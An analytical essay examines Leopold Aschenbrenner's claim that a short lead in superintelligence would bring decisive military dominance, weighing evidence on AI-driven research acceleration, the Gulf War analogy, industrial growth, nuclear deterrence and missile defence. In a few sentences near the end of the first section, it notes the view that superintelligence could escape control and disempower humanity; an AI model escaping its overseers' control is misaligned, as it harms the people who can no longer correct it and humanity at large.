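# Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead in superintelligence would bring decisive military dominance

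## What Aschenbrenner claimed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays about the future of AI, in June 2024. He argued that a state one to three years ahead of its rivals in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would dominate all of them militarily, including nuclear powers. He therefore concluded that the United States must develop superintelligence before China. According to Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis who doubts much of the argument, two documents did most to spread the idea of such a race in 2024: Aschenbrenner's essays and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

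### The author and the essays

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak of sensitive documents, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024). He had earlier done research in economics, and he uses models of economic growth throughout the essays. They came out on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024) and run to about 50,000 words. Fortune (2025) compared their purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet threat.

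Aschenbrenner had already founded an investment firm focused on AI when the essays appeared, so Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned readers that he was not a disinterested party. He stands to profit if AI advances as fast as he predicts. The firm's fund managed about $40 billion at its 2026 peak, and its largest private holding is Anthropic, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

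Aschenbrenner makes the military claim in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*. In chapter II, "From AGI to Superintelligence", he argues that AI will take over AI research and advance quickly from human level to far beyond it, and he lists military advantage as one of the consequences. In chapter IIId, "The Free World Must Prevail", he develops this into an argument about states, discussing how long a lead would have to be, what it would allow the leader to do, and why China could compete. The remaining chapters cover the road to human-level AI, the computing clusters it needs, security at the laboratories, the control of superhuman systems, and a government project to build them.

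### AGI, superintelligence and a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well as skilled people do. Aschenbrenner thinks the most important part of that work is AI research, because an AI that could do it could improve its own successors. He expects superintelligence to run as billions of copies that think orders of magnitude faster than humans, and to be qualitatively smarter, finding solutions that no person could follow.

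He calls the transition between the two levels the intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI speeds up its own development by doing the research. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at all such activities could design still better machines. More concretely, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

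Aschenbrenner measures a lead almost entirely in time, as how long before its rival a state reaches a given level of AI. Calendar time is only a stand-in for what would matter in a war, which is the gap in capability that opens during that time. He acknowledges this in a footnote, where he argues that two years would mean vast differences because progress is already fast and would get faster. A month's lead therefore matters more in a rapid intelligence explosion than in a slow one. He also varies the level of AI he means, referring sometimes to a lead on superintelligence and sometimes to being months behind on AGI. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) raised the same difficulty with Amodei's later writing on this theme, asking which capabilities a country leads on, by how much and for how long.

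### Three versions of the claim

Aschenbrenner sets out his case under the heading "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage." He uses "decisive military advantage" to mean superiority great enough to defeat a rival's armed forces without serious losses. His argument contains three claims of differing strength.

Aschenbrenner's most modest comparison is to the Gulf War. He claims that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could bring as decisive an advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in 100 hours. He says the coalition had a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, so the comparison assumes that a short lead in AI would become a long lead in weapons. Iraq had a large conventional army but no nuclear weapons, so the analogy doesn't apply to a country that has them.

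Aschenbrenner's nuclear claim is much stronger: "A couple years of lead on superintelligence would mean complete dominance." He thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival used it, by tracking submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down the remaining missiles. He means that the leader would wipe out the rival's military power without suffering significant casualties, not that each side could ruin the other.

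Aschenbrenner also considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion is rapid, since months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The side in the lead would not need time to build an arsenal, because the first superintelligences might be enough on their own, even before they were widely deployed. They might shut down opposing forces by hacking, threaten a rival's leaders and their families with limited drone swarms, or engineer bioweapons.

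Aschenbrenner's versions of the claim differ in more than the length of the lead. The Gulf War and nuclear versions assume leads of about the same length, yet within a few paragraphs the defeated party changes from Iraq to a nuclear power and "could" becomes "would". Between the two statements, he lists weapons that superintelligence might produce but does not estimate how long each would take. The months version assumes the shortest lead, and he asserts it least firmly.

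Different evidence would also weaken each version. Much of the nuclear version depends on what he calls an industrial explosion, very fast growth in output once robots and AI can build more robots and factories, because he envisions millions of drones and thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Evidence that factories take years to build would weaken that version but not the hacking argument in the months version, while evidence that armed forces can protect their networks would do roughly the reverse.

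One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes fits poorly with the claim that a lead of months would be decisive. In it, he expects rivals to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before the leader has gained "a sufficient physical advantage", for instance in missile defence or drone swarms. Until then, the leader would have superintelligence but still be vulnerable. If that period is long, a lead of months in AI would not yet bring dominance.

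### Why he compares it with nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons mainly to describe the gap between those who have a technology and those who lack it. He says superintelligence will create a situation unseen since the start of the atomic era. By contrast, he thinks it is highly desirable, but not essential, for the United States and other democracies to lead on stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, because a country that falls behind on one or two such technologies can keep the balance of power with advantages in other areas.

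Aschenbrenner pictures billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, who could speed up research on every sort of weapon at once, along with defences against existing ones. This is the strongest part of the comparison. If AI does become a general source of new technology, a rival that falls behind in one area could no longer compensate in others, as rivals usually do, because the leader would be pulling ahead in those too.

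The nuclear precedent supports Aschenbrenner's claim less well than he suggests. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not gain complete dominance over the Soviet Union. As Mateusz points out, the American bomb prompted the Soviet one. Aschenbrenner could reply that the early bombs were too few and too weak. He makes a related point in chapter II, where he likens AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. The Hiroshima bomb did in one device what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, so it was a more efficient form of existing bombing. The hydrogen bomb, seven years later, multiplied the yield a thousandfold and could annihilate a country. On this analogy, the claim of dominance applies to superintelligence but not to AGI alone.

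### Hedges and dates

Aschenbrenner hedges this claim. In chapter II he calls the error bars on what superintelligence could do "extremely large" and admits that the 2030s are hard to predict. He thinks an overnight intelligence explosion is implausible because experiments need computing power, which automated researchers would have to share. He also says robotics might add a few years of delay. In chapter IIId he grants that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down".

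Aschenbrenner gives that last concession one sentence. He then says that a decisive advantage does not require godlike advances, and that it "seems clear" that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. Most of his caution concerns how fast AI and robots will improve. He says less about what could keep a new weapon from winning a war, such as the difficulty of testing an attack on forces that the enemy hides and keeps changing.

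His dates were specific. He wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and his main path led from there to superintelligence in 2028. He also gave a slower path:

- in 2026 or 2027, AI that does much of an engineer's work but has blind spots, and speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times;
- in 2027 or 2028, AI that automates more than 90% of research and speeds it up at least threefold;
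- in 2028 or 2029, progress at ten times the earlier pace or more, which brings superintelligence.

Either way he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, with the military consequences following over a matter of years.

His view has barely changed since. In a letter to his investors dated 24 November 2026, he expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). According to 凤凰网, he projects in the letter that Claude models will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He notes that he assumed the curve behind both figures rather than fitting it to data.

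### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The idea that whoever first builds such a system could take control of the world is older than the essays. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder to "achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz. Bostrom has also written that this could lead to a singleton, his term for a world order in which one decision-making body at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

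Aschenbrenner does not use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" in the two chapters, but many readers treat his concept and Bostrom's as the same. Mateusz calls them equivalent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) draws heavily on Aschenbrenner for its "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor to develop superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

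The two should be kept apart because governing a defeated country takes more than military strength. It also requires occupation, administration and some degree of consent. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but, by his account, failed each time to secure the government it wanted. In the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's model of a decisive victory, the coalition routed the Iraqi army but left Saddam Hussein in power. A state could therefore have all the military superiority described in the Gulf War version of the claim and still be far from world domination.

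Aschenbrenner moves between the two ideas. He warns that authoritarian states could use superintelligence for world conquest, and he cites the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, an example of conquest and lasting rule. Yet the American victory he hopes for would end in a deal in which rivals accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a promise not to interfere in their affairs. Such a deal falls short of Bostrom's concept and would take less power to achieve.

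Both concepts assume that the state which builds superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues write that this assumption separates those who expect dominance from those who expect superintelligence to escape control and destroy or disempower humanity. Aschenbrenner sees "a real possibility that we will lose control" during the transition, which would leave no state with the lead.

### A conditional forecast

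Aschenbrenner claimed that a state with a long enough lead in superintelligence would be able to defeat the others. As of December 2026, nobody has superintelligence, so the claim is untested. Superintelligence may arrive soon, though. The AI commentator Zvi (2026) wrote in *AI #195* on 19 November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

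Mateusz separates three claims in such a forecast: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to do so is America's best course even after rivals react. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next, though advocates of a race usually treat all three as a single claim.

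Some of the argument's premises can be checked now, though its conclusion cannot. Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026), credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more mixed assessment. It grades the essays' major predictions against evidence from mid-2026 and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

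Aschenbrenner's one clear error was predicting that open-source models would fade. That error is especially relevant to his claim about military dominance, because rivals can download open models and build on them without stealing anything, which makes a lead of years harder to keep. He was right about the pace of AI, so his view on when superintelligence might come deserves consideration. But that record is weak evidence about whether an army equipped with superintelligence could find every submarine.

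## How a short lead in AI would become a long lead in weapons

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons through two accelerations. First, AI would speed up AI research until it produced superintelligence. Superintelligence would then speed up military research and, once it had mastered robotics, industrial production. He expects both accelerations to reach about ten times the old pace, but each needs its own evidence, and the evidence from 2026 is almost entirely about AI research.

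### Automating AI research

Aschenbrenner starts with AI research because people do it entirely on computers, so an AI could take it over without robots or physical laboratories. In *Situational Awareness*, he estimates the size of the automated workforce from the number of chips, assuming the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100s by 2027. At 2024 prices, these chips could produce about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of about 200 million people. He reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading AI laboratory in 2024.

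He thinks the automated researchers could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into a year or less. By his estimate, algorithms had been getting more efficient by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Ten years at that rate would make them 100,000 times more efficient, a gain he likens to the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of computing power for experiments the most serious obstacle. He accepts that a million times more research effort would not bring a million times more progress, and argues only for ten times more. Automated researchers could test ideas at small scale, avoid bugs, and learn to predict which experiments are worth running. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

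Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury put the opposing case to him. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, and Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them worked on other problems and did not know what the laboratories knew. That may be true, but his own estimate of a factor of ten still rests on judgement. He finds it hard to believe that so many excellent researchers could not achieve it.

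Aschenbrenner has more evidence against a second objection, that ideas get harder to find. He estimates that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while research staff at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold, so progress seems to require less than proportional growth in effort. But the laboratories' computing power also grew steeply in those years, and the extra staff did not produce the gain alone.

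### The speed-up so far

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. A small team from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

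Aschenbrenner's slower path begins with a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, so a doubling by October 2026 is on schedule or slightly ahead. The later increases, from 2 times to 10 times, have not happened yet.

The same figure helps to show how much a shortage of computing power holds research back. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling of overall progress to the speed-up in labour behind it. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on both algorithms and the computing power used in training. Only progress in algorithms has sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that number,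 or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas are getting harder to find, which brings it close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

If Cotra is right, researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress, so the shortage of computing power is slowing them greatly. But her square rule implies that a hundredfold gain in labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast, and Aschenbrenner's millions of automated researchers would provide a far larger gain than that. The rule is an assumption, though, and if experiments set a hard limit, adding researchers beyond some point would not speed up progress.

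Estimates of how much coding agents have helped researchers vary widely. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this that the agents have at least doubled what each researcher gets done, though he notes that colleagues disagree.

OpenAI's agents are improving quickly but unevenly. In October 2026 they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an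 automated research intern and aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures, and that people still set its research priorities and judge the results.

OpenAI's spending gives a reason to distrust Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million automated researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers there run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. At the prices and thinking speed Aschenbrenner assumes, an automated researcher costs about 18 cents an hour, so $23,000 a day would employ more than 5,000 of them around the clock. Nobody at OpenAI has the equivalent of 5,000 extra researchers. Aschenbrenner's method counts tokens, and finishing a piece of research takes many more tokens than he allowed for.

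Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. So the first acceleration has probably begun, but the strong evidence for it comes from one company.

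### From years of AI to decades of weapons

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He writes that an army starting with horses and trenches would have tanks within a couple of years, then supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, then stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

Aschenbrenner gives no formula for the resulting gap, but a simple calculation, which is not from his essays, illustrates what his numbers imply. Suppose the leader's military technology advances *k* times as fast as its rival's for *L* years. Measured at the ordinary pace, the leader makes *kL* years of progress while the rival makes *L*, so the gap is (*k* − 1)*L* years of technology.

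| Leader's speed (*k*) | 3-month lead | 1-year lead | 2-year lead | 3-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.25 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3 times | 0.5 years | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 2.25 years | 9 years | 18 years | 27 years |

A century of progress in a decade means a *k* of 10. At that speed, a lead of two to three years produces a technology gap close to the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner ascribes to the coalition in the Gulf War, while a one-year lead falls well short. A three-month lead yields just over two years of technology. The leader would have to progress 81 times as fast as its rival to open a 20-year gap in three months. Aschenbrenner's claim that months could be decisive therefore needs some other mechanism, such as superhuman hacking, that works without new generations of weapons.

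The length of the weapons lead depends almost entirely on *k*, which nobody has measured for weapons research. METR's doubling applies to AI research, which needs little besides computers, while weapons research also needs test ranges, materials and prototypes. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do as much of this work as possible in simulation, and robots to do the rest at ten times human speed. If weapons research only doubled in pace, a three-year lead in AI would produce a three-year lead in weapons.

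The gap would also be temporary unless the leader used it. Once the rival had superintelligence too, it would advance at the same tenfold pace and could reach the leader's earlier position, 27 years ahead, in 2.7 years. The leader would have advanced further by then, but its lead would no longer be growing.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a gap of decades in military technology decides wars. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to entrench. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to the coalition's guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at longer range at night and through dust.

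The military analyst Stephen Biddle thinks this explanation is incomplete. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), he argued that advanced technology kept losses so low only because the Iraqis made mistakes and the coalition was skilled at exploiting them. Units of Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells and gave away the tanks' positions from thousands of metres. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. US Marines mostly drove 1960s-era tanks without thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the better-equipped US Army.

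Biddle used computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which a US cavalry regiment destroyed a Republican Guard brigade. He could change one condition at a time and rerun the battle.

| Change to the simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but do not dig in properly | about 2 |
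| Americans lack thermal sights and air supremacy | 40 |
| Americans attack in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

With both errors corrected, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles even with all their technology. Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but have much less effect on wars between equally skilled ones.

The political scientist Daryl Press objected that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own. Biddle replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that Press had explained a lopsided victory but not the unprecedentedly low losses. Israel won a lopsided victory in 1967 without the weapons of 1991, but its loss rate was more than ten times the coalition's. Aschenbrenner's argument requires low losses as well as victory, since he claims that the leader would win without significant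 casualties.

Not all of Biddle's findings count against Aschenbrenner's claim. In the simulations, either error alone was enough for a rout, so a defender had to be nearly perfect. Biddle also found that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender could safely make. A superintelligence might find mistakes that no human commander would notice, and might also direct its own side's forces more skilfully. The simulations varied only a few technologies of 1991, whereas Aschenbrenner has in mind weapons that nobody has yet conceived.

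The war does not support inferring an easy win from a technological gap alone. Analysts knew a good deal about both sides' weapons before it began, yet every published forecast overestimated coalition casualties, and even the most accurate was too high by a factor of three. Forecasts about weapons that do not yet exist should have much wider error bars.

### Factories and armies

Better weapon designs give no military advantage until an army has the weapons and can use them. James Fearon, a political scientist, makes this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AGI had brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work, he writes, people would still have to turn those ideas into factories and production processes, settling many small policy questions along the way. The armed forces would then face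 thousands more decisions before the drones became a working capability. The people making these decisions disagree about what they want and keep information to themselves, and Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can overcome this.

Aschenbrenner replies that automation would reach production as well. He regards robotics as mainly a software problem, which automated researchers would solve. AI would first manage human workers in factories, and robots would then replace those workers. Labour shortages limit how fast factories can multiply today, but robots could build factories that build more robots. He envisages growth of 30% a year or more, quite possibly several doublings a year. He expects regulation to slow much of the economy, but thinks competition might force governments to remove barriers to military production.

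This answers only part of Fearon's objection. Robots would relieve a shortage of workers, but they would not settle a dispute between an army and a navy over what to build. Governments could settle such disputes faster by handing the decisions to AI, and a country that feared defeat might do so.

Delay would not necessarily erase the lead, either. If both sides need two years to field new weapons, the side with a year's lead in AI will still field them a year earlier. The delay mainly gives the rival more time to steal the designs or attack. It would reduce the leader's advantage more if engineers had to see how one generation of weapons performs before designing the next, because factories and exercises would then limit how fast weapons improve, and *k* would fall.

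The industrial part of the argument also requires growth at the top of Aschenbrenner's range. If the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and its rival's by 2%, the leader would only double in size relative to the rival in three years. That would be a large advantage, but hardly enough for the thousands of interceptors per enemy missile that he imagines. If the leader's economy instead doubled twice a year, its relative size would grow about sixtyfold in the same time.

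Nothing like either rate has appeared. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Aschenbrenner expects the boom only after superintelligence and capable robots, so the figure does not refute him. But it does mean that the pace of AI research can double while the rest of the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

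### Whether the lead would last

Aschenbrenner warns that a country months behind on AGI might be behind permanently. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study by the American think tank RAND, examines when that could happen in the economy. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps growing, so that the follower becomes less and less able to compete.

Two kinds of feedback can widen a lead in AI even if AI never improves itself. Companies that deploy AI use the data they gather to improve it, and they can spend the profits on infrastructure that rivals cannot match. But technology spreads to followers, and the leader can expand its factories and data centres only so fast. RAND found that even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance if the feedback is strong enough, while the follower catches up if it is weaker. Both outcomes occurred across a wide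 range of assumptions, so the study shows what to measure but does not predict which outcome will occur. RAND also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, which gives a worried rival a reason to act early.

How fast technology spreads matters especially for the United States and China. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of years would be decisive, but he undercuts his own premise by also arguing that the United States was on course to have no lead at all. In 2024 he ranked Chinese models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could outbuild the United States because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He also thought China could make adequate AI chips, though at two to three times the cost for the same performance.

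American laboratories had better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner thought might soon be as valuable as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considered their security so weak that China could steal the key ideas, which one person could explain to another in an hour-long call. China could also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and start an intelligence explosion with a copy of the American automated researcher. In the formula, such a theft would cut *L* almost to zero, although China would still need enough chips to run the copies.

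Anthropic's behaviour fits Aschenbrenner's view of how valuable such ideas are. The company told METR that its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, are some months behind the best American ones. The real gap is probably wider, since the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. A six-month lead would become a gap of four and a half years in military technology if the leader progressed ten times as fast as its rival. With the same six-month lead, the United States would have to progress 41 times as fast as China to match the low end of Aschenbrenner's Gulf War gap. Otherwise, it would need a longer lead. The lead could grow if AI sped up American research and not Chinese research, but Chinese laboratories can use their own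 capable AI in the same way.

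## Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A state with a lead of decades in conventional weapons might crush a country like Iraq, but it could not dominate China or Russia unless it could also stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make that possible, and his claim of "complete dominance" depends on it.

### Why a conventional lead is not enough

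Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than whether enough of it would survive. The United States protects its weapons by spreading them across silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

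In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses North Korea to show how much this capability is worth. He points out that the country has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Without them, it would need a great power as an ally. Despite having thousands more warheads, the United States has not been able to depose the Kim family or force North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons.

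Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about what is at stake, and a government fighting for survival will accept a very high risk. An AI-driven economic boom or an unbeatable army would therefore give the country leading in AI much less leverage over a nuclear power than over a non-nuclear state such as Iraq.

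Deterrence does not protect everything a country cares about, however. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) infer that a country with AGI could win proxy wars even if its rivals kept their deterrents. They argue that if the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. That would be a serious defeat, but it would fall far short of complete dominance by China.

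### How Aschenbrenner thinks a deterrent could fail

A disarming first strike destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate effectively. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner envisages a strike that would combine tracking, missile defence and sabotage by drones. He also mentions the possibility that wholly new science could, for example, provide a way to deactivate every warhead remotely. He covers all this in one paragraph and does not discuss how a rival might protect its weapons.

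Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the difficulty of finding them in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that two of them sometimes collide. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But an attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

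AI seems better suited to finding missile launchers on trucks. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that AI could search them. Even an approximate location would greatly reduce the area an attacker had to strike.

Without superintelligence, the US and Israel weakened Iran's missile force in the 2026 war but did not destroy it. *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) reports that their strikes helped cut Iran's ballistic missile launches from over 430 on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week. Yet Israeli officials estimated that Iran still had 160 launchers on 11 March. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that Iranian missiles and drones killed three American soldiers at an air base in Jordan in July. The attackers had weeks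 to find the launchers of a country with weak air defences, whereas a nuclear first strike would have to succeed within minutes or hours.

### Missile defence against Iran's attacks

Aschenbrenner's evidence for missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted "99%" of some 300 missiles. The rate was lower for ballistic missiles, which matter most for nuclear deterrence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) reports that Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, and that about nine of the ballistic missiles hit Israel. US officials also said that about half of Iran's missiles failed in flight, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*. If so, only about 60 ballistic missiles reached the defences and nine got through,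 an interception rate of about 85%.

In its next attack, in October 2024, Iran left out the drones and cruise missiles and launched about 200 ballistic missiles, of more reliable types, in quick succession at a few targets. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* estimates that Israel's lower layers of defence stopped about 80% of the missiles that reached the Tel Aviv area but only 65% at Nevatim airbase, the target of about half the missiles. Israel may have defended the airbase less vigorously because it is mostly open ground, so the Tel Aviv figure is probably the fairer measure of what those defences can do.

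| Iranian attack | Ballistic missiles launched | Missiles that got through |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 120 | about 9 |
| October 2024 | about 200 | 44 or 45 |
| June 2025 | about 500 | 50 to 60 |
| 2026 war, to late March | about 1,560 | less than 10% |

The results improved after October 2024 partly because Israel, and later the United States, attacked Iran's launchers, so Iran could fire only smaller salvos. Aschenbrenner has this kind of combined strategy in mind.

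Stopping 90% of missiles is a good result against conventional warheads but not against nuclear ones. In October 2024, 32 missiles got through to Israel's Nevatim air base without damaging any aircraft. If a nuclear power had 100 warheads left after a first strike and the defender intercepted 90 of them, the other ten could destroy ten cities.

The United States would also be harder to defend than Israel, because it is much larger and because Russia and China could surround their warheads with decoys. Iran's missiles probably did not carry decoys, yet Israel and the US Navy used about 30 interceptors in October 2024 to stop at most 15 of them in space.

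Interceptors also run out. In 12 days in June 2025, the United States fired about a quarter of the THAAD interceptors it had ever bought. Each cost $12.7 million, and the United States planned to buy only 37 in the 2026 fiscal year. By July 2026 it had about 250 left, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. A US official told Turse that American forces were letting some missiles through when they judged no American lives were at risk.

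The robot factories that Aschenbrenner expects could end this shortage, but they would not solve the problem of decoys. Interceptors also depend on radars that a rival can attack. Iran, for example, struck an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion.

### How reliable a first strike must be

Aschenbrenner claims that the leader could win "without taking significant casualties", so its attack would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99.9%, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 10%. At 99.99%, it falls to about 1%.

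Missile defence would make the task easier, because neither it nor the strike would have to be perfect by itself. If each surviving launcher fired one missile with one warhead, and interceptors stopped 90% of them, an attack that was 99% reliable would protect the attacker as well as a 99.9% reliable attack without missile defence.

This calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. In practice the failures would probably be linked, because one software error or one convincing type of decoy could spoil many attacks at once. If they were perfectly linked, the attacker would have a 99% chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1% chance of destroying none. On average one launcher would survive, the same as with independent failures. Linked failures make complete success more likely, but a failed strike could leave the rival's whole force intact.

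How much damage a leader would accept is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics in the field think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States, while US policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A leader who agreed with that policy might risk an imperfect strike, or be more credible when threatening one. But the victory Aschenbrenner describes is not one in which the United States loses two cities.

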